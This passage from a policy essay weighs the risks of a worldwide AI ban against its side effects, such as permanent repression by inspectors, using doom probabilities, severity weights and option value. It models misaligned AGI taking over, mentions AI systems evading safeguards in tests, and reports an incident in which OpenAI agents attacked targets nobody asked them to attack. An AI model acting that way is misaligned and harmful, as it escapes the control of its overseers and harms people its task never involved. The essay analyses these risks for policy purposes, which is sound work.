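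She also thinks that the danger of a sudden takeover by a superintelligence calls for centralised control, much like efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, while accumulating harms call for many bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find. If she is right, an analyst who assumes that a centrally enforced ban would block every route to catastrophe is overestimating the ban.

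### One project or many

Dependence also matters when the same danger recurs. A speculative internet forum post, written partly in answer to Soares, argues that AI doom is both conjunctive and disjunctive, because any single AGI project causes doom only if several conditions hold together, but humanity has to survive every project.

The argument gives four conditions for the first project, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold:

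- The AGI pursues goals in a way that would give it a reason to take over if it were misaligned (35 per cent).
- Its developers fail to align it (25 per cent).
- It gains access to real-world resources (75 per cent).
- It is powerful enough to cause doom, alone or together with other AI systems (80 per cent).

The product is 5.25 per cent. A much more pessimistic set of guesses (65, 85, 85 and 95 per cent) still gives less than 50 per cent for the first project. The author estimates about 25 per cent for all projects over time.

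The step from 5 to 25 per cent depends on how the projects are related. The author expects a very large number of AGIs with highly correlated outcomes, and thinks the risk from each will fall as developers gain experience and aligned AI systems help them. If the projects were independent and the risk from each stayed at 5.25 per cent, the total would be 27.6 per cent for six projects and 66 per cent for twenty. An estimate of 25 per cent for a very large number of projects therefore requires that they share most of their risk or that the risk from each new one falls quickly.

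The value of a ban that stops only some projects also depends on how correlated their outcomes are. Cutting six independent projects to three would lower the risk from 27.6 to 14.9 per cent. But if every project used the same alignment method and they would all succeed or fail together, the risk would be 5.25 per cent with either six projects or three. The author also supports limiting who can build AGI because developers outside the specialist laboratories would probably be less careful. This could justify restrictions even if outcomes at the careful laboratories were perfectly correlated.

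The probabilities are guesses, and the four conditions cover only doom that AI causes directly, so they leave out most misuse. The argument's logical point is more persuasive. Anyone can describe the same event as a long chain of conditions or a long list of alternatives, so the length of the chain or list is weak evidence of how likely the event is. For example, ten conditions that each have a 99 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, all hold about 90 per cent of the time.

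### What to ask forecasters

An analyst can allow for overlap by asking forecasters for a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how strongly two events go together, but most of that range is impossible for rare events. If one event has a 5 per cent chance and another has a 10 per cent chance, the coefficient is at most 0.69, when the rarer event never happens without the other, and at least −0.08, when the two never happen together. A forecaster who answered −0.3 to indicate that the events are mildly opposed would be giving an impossible value.

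Even an accurate correlation coefficient doesn't determine the total risk. In the two-world model, any two of the original routes have a correlation of about 0.30, and the baseline is 13.7 per cent. In another model, a single shock has a 1.6 per cent chance of completing all five routes at once, and each route otherwise has an independent chance of about 3.5 per cent. The average for each route is still 5 per cent and the correlation is still about 0.30, but the baseline is 17.6 per cent. The coefficient also doesn't identify the causes the routes share, so it is little help in finding a measure to address them.

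It is better to ask for probabilities within named scenarios. The scenarios should cover every possibility without overlapping, and people should be able to tell which one they are in before any catastrophe happens. A reasonable dividing line would be whether the United States and China have agreed to inspect each other's data centres by 2030. "AI goes badly" is unsuitable as a scenario because it assumes the outcome forecasters are supposed to predict.

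For each scenario, forecasters would estimate:

- how likely the scenario is, with and without an attempted ban, since the attempt might itself change the chance of an inspection agreement;
- how likely each original route is, with and without the attempt;
- how likely each opened route is, with and without the attempt.

If the routes still share important causes within a scenario, the organisers could divide it further. They could also ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, with and without the attempt, instead of asking about each route separately. The forecasters would then have to allow for any remaining overlap themselves. As a check, each forecaster's average across scenarios should match their overall estimate. If it doesn't, the forecaster has to revise one or the other.

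Answers in this form can reveal disagreements that an overall score hides. In the two-world model, when repression is equally likely in both worlds, the ban raises total risk by only 0.2 percentage points. But it lowers the risk in the bad world from 92.9 to 41.3 per cent and raises it in the good world from 4.9 to 10.9 per cent. The ban breaks even when the chance of the bad world is 10.4 per cent, so two people could accept these four figures and still disagree about the ban because one puts that chance at 8 per cent and the other at 15 per cent. Evidence about which world this is would help them more than a better estimate of any single route. If governments could find out in time and adopted the ban only in the bad world, total risk would fall to 8.5 per cent.

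## Side effects that cannot be undone

Comparing total probabilities treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If a ban lowered the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points and raised the chance of permanent dictatorship by nine (invented figures), total risk would fall slightly. But someone who thought the dictatorship much worse than extinction could reasonably reject the ban.

Extinction leaves nobody to recover. After an unrecoverable collapse, some people survive but can never rebuild. Under permanent repression, civilisation continues, but nobody can remove the regime. A disaster may kill vast numbers of people and still be recoverable. For example, the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years before a foreign army overthrew them, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours recounts in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. The usual definition of catastrophe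 excludes such disasters, so an analyst who uses it should report the victims separately.

### Ranking the outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between the first war and peace, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. On this view, a collapse from which people never recover is nearly as bad as extinction. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would put more weight on how many of them die.

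Permanent repression is harder to classify. According to an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours article, Toby Ord counts an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe because future generations would lose any chance of a good life. 80,000 Hours considers such a fate as bad as extinction or worse. The blogger thedavidsj, who opposes severe controls on computing, thinks it could plausibly be worse than having no future, because of the suffering and the loss of liberty.

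Others could consider the regime less bad than extinction if they think most lives under it would still be worth living. A longer-lasting regime at least means more lives if those lives are worth living, but it adds to the harm if they are worse than not living.

Other cases are intermediate. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines an existential catastrophe without extinction, in which an AI takes power from humanity but conserves the species, as people conserve giant pandas. The essay also asks why only drastic losses should matter, since an event could make a poor distribution of power or a bad set of values effectively permanent (a "lock-in") and still leave much of the future's value intact. 80,000 Hours describes a regime that entrenches itself in one large country and leaves the rest of the world free.

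### A severity weight

An analyst can include these judgements by giving the opened outcome a severity weight, *w*. If the original catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, the opened one counts as a loss of *w*. With R as the residual risk and *q* as the probability of the opened route, the expected loss is

L = R + (1 − R)*qw*.

When *w* is 1, this equals the total risk from the netting formula. The result is an expected loss and no longer a probability.

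Suppose the original catastrophe is extinction, and count its value as zero. Let V be the value of the future humanity would otherwise have, and U the value of its future under the regime. Then *w* = (V − U)/V, or 1 − U/V. The weight is below 1 if the future under the regime is better than extinction, and above 1 if it is worse.

In the invented five-route example, the ban cuts the original risk from 22.6 to 4.9 per cent. If it also creates a 30 per cent chance of permanent repression, total risk rises to 33.4 per cent, so the ban is harmful if the two outcomes are equally bad. If repression is *w* times as bad as the original catastrophe, the expected loss with the ban is 4.9 + 28.5*w*, which is less than 22.6 whenever *w* is below about 0.62. Someone who thinks repression is half as bad as the original catastrophe should therefore support the ban, while someone who thinks it is three-quarters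 as bad should not.

Conversely, with a weight above 1, a measure can lower total risk and still leave people worse off in expectation. With a 10 per cent chance of repression, the ban lowers total risk from 22.6 to 14.4 per cent. But if repression is twice as bad as the original catastrophe, the ban raises the expected loss from 22.6 to 23.9.

| Severity weight *w* | Break-even probability of repression |
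|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 37.3% |
| 1 | 18.6% |
| 2 | 9.3% |
| 5 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 1.9% |

With a 30 per cent chance of repression, any weight above about 3.3 makes the expected loss greater than 1, which implies that the ban is worse than certain extinction. An analyst who reaches that result should either reject the ban or check whether they really believe the weight.

The weight *w* also applies to the risk of repression without the ban. Suppose permanent repression has a 4 per cent chance without the ban and a 10 per cent chance with it. The ban then lowers expected loss if *w* is below about 2.8. If repression were impossible without the ban, the limit would be about 1.9.

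The original routes may need their own weights, since gradual disempowerment could leave people alive and fairly comfortable. An analyst also has to avoid counting doubts about permanence twice. If *q* is already the chance of repression that lasts forever, the possibility that the regime falls is no reason to reduce *w* as well.

People who are unsure about *w* shouldn't average their guesses, because the result depends on the unit they use. Suppose someone thinks repression is equally likely to be 0.3 times or 3 times as bad as extinction. If extinction is the unit, repression averages 1.65. If repression is the unit, extinction averages 1.83, which makes repression about 0.55 times as bad as extinction. With a 15 per cent chance of repression, the ban breaks even at a *w* of 1.24, so the choice of unit determines whether it looks worthwhile. It is safer to show the result for each guess.

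### Would the regime really last?

80,000 Hours explains that totalitarian regimes have always fallen to some combination of foreign enemies, internal resistance and succession problems. The Nazi regime, for example, lasted 12 years. Advanced AI could remove all three threats by giving one state overwhelming military power, detecting resistance before it grows, and pursuing a dictator's goals after he or she dies.

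80,000 Hours thinks that most, and possibly all, plausible ways of making such a regime permanent depend on advanced AI. An effective ban on advanced AI would therefore remove the inspectors' best means of staying in power forever. They might build a brutal regime, but it would probably still face a succession crisis. The regime is most likely to become permanent if the people who capture the inspection system exempt themselves from the ban, or if existing AI is already good enough to keep them in power.

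### The value of keeping a choice open

Weights represent how bad a permanent outcome would be. Irreversibility also affects when to decide, because people can't revise an irreversible decision when they learn more. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers whether to destroy public forests for a ring road around Paris. A planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk. That same year, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a similar argument about developing wild land, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out a simple version.

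There are two periods. If someone develops the land in the first, it stays developed in the second. If not, they can choose again in the second period, when they know what each use of the land is worth. Let B₁ be the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, with 0 for preserved land and 1 for developed land. The expected values of the two first-period choices are

preserve: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}]

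develop: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)].

E means the average over all the cases that might turn out to be true. After preserving the land, the owner gets the average value of the better choice in each case. A planner who ignores learning would instead use the better of the two averages, max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}. This is never higher than the owner's average, and the difference between them is the option value.

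Suppose, with invented numbers, that developed land will be worth 10 and preserved land will be worth either 0 or 18, with equal probability. Preserved land is worth 9 on average, so a planner who ignores the chance to learn its value later would develop now. A planner who waits to learn the value can develop if it is 0 and preserve if it is 18. Waiting therefore yields 14 on average, so the option value is 14 − 10 = 4.

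The value of keeping options open by waiting comes from information, so it disappears if people will learn nothing new or if nothing they learn would change the decision. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates this value of learning from the net value of waiting. People may learn something useful by waiting, but waiting can still be a mistake because of what happens in the meantime.

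Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that every loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs only forwards. He distinguishes two meanings that are more useful, one concerning flexibility, as in the option-value argument, and another concerning losses that are unique or different in kind, such as the extinction of a species. A unique loss of this kind can justify a high severity weight even if waiting would yield no new information.

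### When both choices may be final

In the Paris case, only building the road was irreversible. With AI, both deploying a dangerous system and installing a permanent control regime may be irreversible. The same problem arises in environmental policy, where the OECD notes that spending on a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, as when a country builds equipment that has only one use. Option value can therefore support waiting before a ban as well as waiting before deployment.

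thedavidsj argues that whether a delay to AI can be undone depends on how it is achieved. A delay that requires draconian control of the world's computing power may be as final as the disaster it is meant to prevent. thedavidsj is responding to people who want to slow AI, who often argue that a delay loses little because humanity can still enjoy the benefits later, whereas extinction is final.

The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2008) makes a broader version of this objection. He warns that exaggerated fears of doom might be used to justify a world government, which could be a greater threat than the dangers it was supposed to address. He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. For instance, many countries that did nothing about poverty grew rich anyway, while many that waged total war on it starved.

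Experience with poverty is a poor guide to extinction risk, because a country that chose the wrong economic policy could see the results and change course. Inaction on AI preserves the chance to change course only if nobody builds AI whose effects cannot be undone in the meantime.

Caplan, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one.

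These figures support his claim that political unity is dangerous, but they don't measure the effect of choosing it. The 25 per cent figure is higher partly because it includes cases where a totalitarian state conquers every other country. Also, a ban enforced by rival governments would leave many countries in existence.

### Learning before committing

Suppose the ban in the five-route example is certain to hold and impossible to undo. Nobody knows whether its inspection system has a 5 or a 30 per cent chance of leading to permanent repression, and the two figures are equally likely. The figures are invented, and both kinds of catastrophe count as equally bad.

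| Chance of repression | Total risk with the ban | Total risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.7% | 22.6% |
| 30% | 33.4% | 22.6% |
| Unknown, averaging 17.5% | 21.5% | 22.6% |

If governments have to decide now, they should adopt the ban, since total risk is 21.5 per cent with it and 22.6 per cent without it. If they can first learn the true chance of repression, they should adopt the ban only if that chance is 5 per cent. Total risk is then equally likely to be 9.7 or 22.6 per cent, an average of 16.1 per cent. Learning first lowers average risk by 5.4 points compared with adopting the ban now, while adopting it now lowers risk by 1.1 points compared with having no ban.

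If governments could reliably repeal the ban before anyone captured it, they could adopt it, learn about the inspectors, and get much of the same benefit without waiting. The 5.4 points measure what they would lose by committing to a ban they cannot undo.

But someone may deploy a catastrophic system while governments study the question. If waiting adds a separate risk *x*, total risk becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − 0.161). The total reaches 21.5 per cent when *x* is about 6.4 per cent, so waiting loses its advantage if it adds more risk than that. People who expect dangerous systems within a few years will therefore reject a delay that others consider prudent.

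The opportunity to adopt a ban may also disappear, perhaps because the chips have become too common to track. In this example, waiting is still better if the chance that a ban will remain possible is at least 17 per cent. That threshold is low because committing now is hardly better than never having a ban. If the ban's immediate benefit were larger, losing the opportunity would matter much more.

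Real evidence would also be less clear than the example assumes. If an investigation gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time, total risk after learning would be 18.5 per cent, and waiting could add at most about 3.7 per cent risk and still be worthwhile. If it were right less than about 55 per cent of the time, it would be useless, because the ban would still look slightly better than no ban even after an unfavourable report.

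Governments would also need a way to learn about *q*. They may learn little about how inspectors behave once they have power by studying the question for longer. They would probably learn more from a trial in a few data centres, with inspectors who cannot read private messages, and the trial would be easier to reverse. But it might not show what happens when a head of government wants to take control of the whole system.

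### Delay, lapse and accumulation

A ban that only delays the original routes can raise the eventual chance of catastrophe, even if it looks successful until it ends. Suppose it holds for thirty years and then collapses, leaving the five routes exactly as dangerous as before. If enforcing it created a 10 per cent chance of permanent repression, the long-run risk would be 1 − 0.774 × 0.9, or 30.4 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent without the ban. The thirty-year delay would still be worth a great deal to the people alive at the time.

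In this example, the delay would lower long-run risk only if people used it to reduce the danger from the original routes from 22.6 per cent to below 14 per cent. A proposal for a temporary ban should therefore explain what will happen during the ban, such as alignment research, and how much safer that is likely to make AI.

A ban that ends suddenly can be more dangerous than one that ends gradually. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that investors might keep funding research during a ban and release everything afterwards. Suppose the hypothetical ban has a 30 per cent chance of lapsing, and the chance of repression is 10 per cent whether it lapses or not. If a lapse only returns the original risk to 22.6 per cent, total risk is 19.2 per cent and the ban is still worthwhile. If the rush after a lapse pushes the original risk above about 35 per cent, attempting the ban does more harm than good.

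Even a small yearly chance of capture accumulates the longer a ban lasts. If the chance is *y* each year, the chance of at least one capture in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *y*)ⁿ. If *y* is 0.5 per cent, an invented figure, and every capture is permanent, the chance of permanent capture is 9.5 per cent after 20 years, 22.2 per cent after 50 and 39.4 per cent after 100. It passes the break-even probability from the five-route example, 18.6 per cent, after about 41 years.

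Whether this counts decisively against a long ban depends on how the risk from the original routes to catastrophe changes over time. If those routes are dangerous mainly during a single transition, while people learn to build powerful AI safely, their risk does not keep growing but the risk from the inspectors does, so a long ban looks worse. If every new generation of AI adds danger, both risks accumulate, and the analyst has to calculate both over the same number of years.

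Published estimates of the risk of permanent totalitarianism cover very different periods. 80,000 Hours puts the risk at about 0.3 per cent over roughly the next century, by multiplying a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed. Caplan's estimate is 5 per cent over a thousand years, or about 0.5 per cent a century if the risk is spread evenly. The two estimates are therefore fairly close, though they define permanence differently and neither assumes a worldwide ban.

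### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry date on a ban limits how much the risk of capture accumulates. If that risk is 0.5 per cent a year, a ban that ends after ten years creates a 4.9 per cent chance of capture, compared with 39.4 per cent for a ban that lasts a century. But an expiry date can't remove someone who has already captured the system and ignores the date. It protects people mainly against officials who would keep their powers out of habit, and much less against a dictator. AI companies would also know exactly when to have their new systems ready, which makes a rush more likely.

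Governments could reduce that danger by letting the powers expire before the limits on AI. For example, inspectors' authority to read private messages might end after two years unless legislatures renewed it, while the cap on training stayed in place. When it was time to end the cap, governments could raise it in stages. Wiener describes a similar approach for drugs and vehicles, in which regulators learn from each phase of use before letting more people use the product.

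Review clauses require officials to reconsider a rule at set times. Wiener says some American risk regulation already includes reviews every five or ten years, and he wants such reviews to look for unintended side effects as well as intended benefits. Reviews cost money and create uncertainty for people who invest based on existing rules, so he recommends them mainly where officials can expect to learn a lot or where conditions are changing quickly. AI seems to meet both conditions.

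But Wiener's doubt about learning from disasters that could end civilisation applies to reviews too, since there may be nobody left to revise the rule after the first failure. Such disasters are also too rare to give regulators practice, and the public may not demand action in time. *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a lecture Wiener gave for it, attributes the neglect of such dangers partly to people's difficulty imagining events they have never experienced and to the numbing effect of very large losses.

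Ten years without a permanent capture is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a reviewer thinks the yearly chance of capture is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05 per cent (these figures are also invented). Ten years without a capture are 95.1 per cent likely on the first figure and 99.5 per cent likely on the second. After those ten years, the reviewer should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50 to 49 per cent. The same arithmetic applies when AI companies cite years without a catastrophe as proof that their systems are safe.

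Reviews can still help if they examine smaller failures. Wiener recommends learning from near-misses and thinks regulators can still learn from local and regional catastrophes. A reviewer could count unauthorised searches, court orders that inspectors disobeyed, and attempts by governments to dismiss independent officials. To track the AI risk that the measures are meant to reduce, the reviewer could also count AI systems that evaded their safeguards during tests.

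But small failures may not reveal what the largest one would look like. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares building superintelligence to launching a space probe. Engineers test a probe in a vacuum chamber and learn from earlier missions, but each mission is different, and they may be unable to repair a probe that fails in space. Similarly, inspectors might obey every court order for ten years because nobody powerful has yet told them to disobey.

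A review clause needs to give reviewers some way to enforce their findings. If they rely on the inspectors for information and work for the same government, they may discover a dangerous concentration of power only when it is too late to do anything about it. Rival governments would have a stronger check if each could still withdraw its own data centres from inspection, but this would also make it easier for one of them to end the ban suddenly.

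## Comparing catastrophes when the numbers are weak

People who study global catastrophes have almost no accident records, unlike the regulators who assessed child seats on aircraft. One of the few full-length attempts to compare global catastrophes is about asteroids.

### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

A nuclear explosion might push a large asteroid off a collision course with Earth, but keeping nuclear explosives ready for this purpose might also make nuclear war more likely. In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (2019), Seth Baum tried to work out whether such a programme would raise or lower risk overall. Baum, who also co-wrote the fault tree for superintelligence catastrophe, directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank.

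Baum began with the target risk, an asteroid collision. According to GCRI's summary under the same title, researchers can probably estimate this risk better than any other global catastrophic risk, although they know much less about what a collision would do to human societies. He counted only what nuclear explosives would add to other ways of deflecting an asteroid, such as hitting it with a spacecraft. If governments also use those methods, they may need nuclear explosives only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are rare but extremely destructive.

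He then considered how a deflection programme might affect violent conflict. Nuclear states might keep weapons they would otherwise dismantle, and the chance of a nuclear attack might change. The worry about disarmament has some basis, since Scientific American described a NASA report on diverting asteroids as a counterargument to calls for a world without nuclear weapons. But the fact that people make this argument doesn't show that a government would keep a weapon because of it.

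Even if a programme did leave more nuclear weapons in the world, it might not increase the risk of war. Larger arsenals make a major war more deadly, but they may also make governments more afraid to start one. As an invented example, suppose that large arsenals mean a 10 per cent chance of a war that kills a billion people, or 100 million expected deaths, and that a war with small arsenals would kill 300 million. If having small arsenals raised the chance of war to 20 per cent, expected deaths would fall to 60 million, but at 40 per cent they would rise to 120 million. Whether larger arsenals increase expected deaths therefore depends on how well they deter war, and nobody knows that precisely enough to settle the question.

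Baum therefore reached no definite conclusion. He thought nuclear deflection would tend to increase risk overall, but he had low confidence in this judgement and called the paper a first attempt.

Better asteroid data would not have helped him much, as a rough comparison shows. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in a million from asteroids and comets and about one in a thousand from nuclear war. On those figures, a programme that prevented every catastrophic impact would do more harm than good if it increased the nuclear risk by more than a thousandth of its present size. Nobody can estimate the effects of nuclear policy that precisely. Unless the programme has almost no effect on the risk of war, whether it does more good than harm depends on whether it raises or lowers that risk.

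Baum returned to the subject in a 2021 paper, which GCRI summarises in *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*. He found that nuclear deflection would conflict with disarmament only in future decades, if the world had far fewer nuclear weapons than today. Nuclear deflection could still violate treaties or weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He proposed a multi-criteria framework for such decisions that includes these concerns alongside the risks of collisions and nuclear attacks.

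He also found an ancillary benefit of planetary defence. An asteroid exploding in the atmosphere can look like a nuclear attack, and he listed seven past events that might have led to war by mistake. One was a 2018 explosion above the Bering Sea that released as much energy as 173 kilotons of TNT. Programmes that detect such objects and warn the world's armed forces could prevent mistaken retaliation. Early detection also leaves more time to deflect an asteroid without nuclear explosives, so it may be a risk-superior move.

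Some people think the dangers of asteroid deflection are exaggerated. Founders Pledge's *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB (small solar system body) Deflection* addresses the worry, popularized by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it. Hitting a small target with an asteroid is harder than making one miss Earth. The asteroid would also take months to arrive, so the victims might have time to deflect it. Nuclear states already have faster weapons, and a group that wanted to kill everyone would find biological weapons much cheaper.

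These are good reasons to think Sagan's scenario is unlikely, at least until people settle other parts of the solar system. But they don't address Baum's worry about the nuclear explosives themselves. His own later finding about disarmament is a better reply, since it removes one of his concerns for as long as arsenals remain large.

### What interviews can add

Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues studied a wider set of tradeoffs without trying to calculate the net effect. They interviewed experts about 20 climate interventions, including ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air and to reflect sunlight back into space. *The multiplication of risk in carbon removal pathways*, published by the Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative, describes the results. The researchers sorted the answers into 12 groups of risk-risk tradeoffs, covering institutions and governance, technology and the environment,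 and behaviour and future generations. One familiar behavioural tradeoff is that people may make less effort to cut emissions now if they expect to remove the carbon later.

Interviews are a good way to find side effects, because experts in different fields notice different things, but a poor way to rank them. Many experts may mention a side effect because it is well known rather than because it is likely, and one large risk can outweigh eleven small ones. The interviews also can't fully support the researchers' claim that tackling a risk in one area ["only unleashes another type of risk"]() elsewhere. They show that experts expect side effects from these interventions, but the benefits could still be much larger.

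A list can also leave out options. Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023) warns that weighing solar geoengineering against climate change can make them look like the only two choices, when societies could also change faster, remove more carbon or accept a temporary overshoot of their temperature target. *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions* makes a similar criticism and adds that such comparisons play down how responses affect one another. Comparing a worldwide AI ban only with an unrestricted race would have the same flaw, because governments could slow AI development without banning it.

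### Deciding without a good estimate of *q*

A break-even probability is useful even if *q*, the probability of the opened route, is unknown. But it depends on the baseline risk and on how well the measure works, which may also be guesses. The analyst can give each input a range and check whether the net risk change has the same sign across all the ranges.

Suppose a measure cuts the baseline risk P₀ by a fraction *e*. If the opened route is independent of the others, the net risk change is

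*q* − P₀[1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)].

A higher P₀ or *e* always makes the measure look better, and a higher *q* always makes it look worse, so the analyst only needs to calculate the most and least favourable combinations.

This example uses invented ranges for a ban, with a baseline risk of 10 to 40 per cent, a cut in that risk of 40 to 90 per cent, and a *q* of 1 to 10 per cent. The ban lowers total risk by 35 percentage points in the most favourable case and raises it by 5.4 points in the least favourable. Since the ban could help or hurt within these ranges, anyone who claims to know which needs better evidence.

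By this test, evidence that *q* is below 4.3 per cent would settle the question, because the ban would then lower total risk for all values in the other two ranges. Evidence that the ban would work extremely well would not be enough, since even a perfect ban would leave total risk unchanged if the baseline risk and *q* were both 10 per cent.

The least favourable case may be unrealistic. If AI catastrophe and repression share causes, a very low baseline risk may seldom occur with a very high *q*. The analyst should leave out combinations that make no sense. The test is also easy to abuse, because someone who dislikes a measure can widen the ranges until the sign becomes uncertain.

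Looking for side effects could go on forever. A ban might hurt chip makers, which might weaken Taiwan's economy, which might change the chance of a war. Under Graham and Wiener's rule, which is based on the value of information, analysts should keep going only while further study is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the expense and delay.

For example, suppose a measure lowers total risk by 3 points, not counting one possible side effect. There is a 10 per cent chance that the side effect adds 8 points and a 90 per cent chance that it adds nothing (these figures are invented). On average the measure still lowers risk by 2.2 points, so a government that had to decide now should adopt it. If a study could first show whether the side effect adds risk, the government would avoid a net increase of 5 points in one case out of ten, lowering risk by another 0.5 points on average. The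 study is therefore worth doing if the delay adds less than 0.5 points of risk.

A side effect that could add at most 2 points would not be worth studying for this decision, however uncertain it was, because no result could change the choice. But two such side effects together might change it, so analysts should consider small side effects together before dismissing them.

### Speculative side effects

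There is a reasonable case for giving speculative side effects less weight. It may take years to refute a disaster that someone imagined in an afternoon, so a measure's opponents can always add another. Most imagined disasters also never happen. If the only evidence for a 10 per cent risk is one person's plausible story, a sensible reader might lower the estimate to 2 per cent.

But the target risk may be just as speculative. *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian science magazine Qubit, reports that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10 to 30 per cent, but that scientists as a whole are far from agreeing. No AI has ever taken over a country, but many governments have used surveillance against their opponents. The speculative part of the repression route is the claim that the regime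 could last forever.

Discounting only one side of a comparison can reverse the result. Suppose someone estimates that a measure removes 6 points of risk and adds 8 (invented figures again, ignoring overlaps). Halving only the added risk makes the measure look beneficial, although it would still look harmful if both figures were halved. The discount for each route should depend on the evidence for that route, whichever side it is on. Grossi's suggestion that a future AI might treat humans as a threat because they once tried to prevent its existence deserves a much larger discount than the possibility that a government takes over an inspection agency.

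Founders Pledge recommends general work on arms control and international coordination over work on one imagined weapon, because nobody can predict which new weapons will matter. The designers of an AI ban could likewise invest in independent courts and shared control of the inspectors, which would protect people against many abuses, including some nobody has thought of.

### The precautionary principle

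The precautionary principle is supposed to help people decide when they lack reliable probabilities. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing only that a lack of full scientific certainty about serious or irreversible damage was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Under stronger versions, people should avoid a potentially dangerous activity until somebody shows that it is safe.

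Sunstein objects that the strong principle forbids every option when each carries a serious risk. It would forbid building advanced AI, which might cause a catastrophe, and also a worldwide ban, which might lead to permanent dictatorship. It would even forbid doing nothing, because that leaves the danger from AI in place. He thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people focus on some risks and ignore the rest.

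The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version, based on an idea of John Rawls's. Under this version, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad only if they lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain by taking a bigger chance, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The feared outcomes must also be realistic, so that far-fetched disasters don't determine the choice.

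This avoids Sunstein's objection mostly by providing no guidance in the hardest cases. An AI ban may be one of them, since the worst outcome may be a permanent catastrophe with or without it. The condition about gains is doubtful too, since many people hope that AI will cure diseases that would otherwise kill them or their families.

The narrower principle is useful when caution can do no worse than cost money. Three more months of safety tests might cost a company a lot but are unlikely to do permanent harm, unless a more reckless rival gets ahead in the meantime. Much of the 2026 argument about slowing AI was over how seriously to take that exception.

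### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

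The letter contains no probabilities and mentions no harmful side effects of slowing down. Some signatories raised concerns in separate statements collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. One OpenAI employee promised to fight against a permanent pause, and another mentioned antitrust problems. Mowshowitz argues that without preparation, governments may be unable to coordinate or may have to use much worse methods. If he is right, the letter's proposal has the ancillary benefit of making harsh emergency controls less likely.

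Nate Soares thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or at least 90 per cent. These figures are for the target risk, so they don't help estimate the side effects.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. He says he changed his mind partly because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. His plan would embed outside evaluators in every leading AI company, have companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training new models. He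 thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could ["greatly reduce the risk"]() of something going seriously wrong, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

He does acknowledge that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown designed so that China cannot overtake the United States and its allies, with limits on chip exports and better protection against the theft of models. He therefore treats a Chinese lead as something the plan must prevent, rather than as a risk to weigh against the plan's benefits.

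Amodei's critics disagree about which side effect of his plan matters. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks the plan would help China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead ["more asserted than demonstrated"](). He asks how large the lead would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and to giving so much power to Amodei, whose company is winning the race and preparing to go public.

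The AI Futures Project published a much more detailed plan in July. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the writing, ranks the risks of going too slowly:

1. The agreement might collapse before people have used the time well. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.
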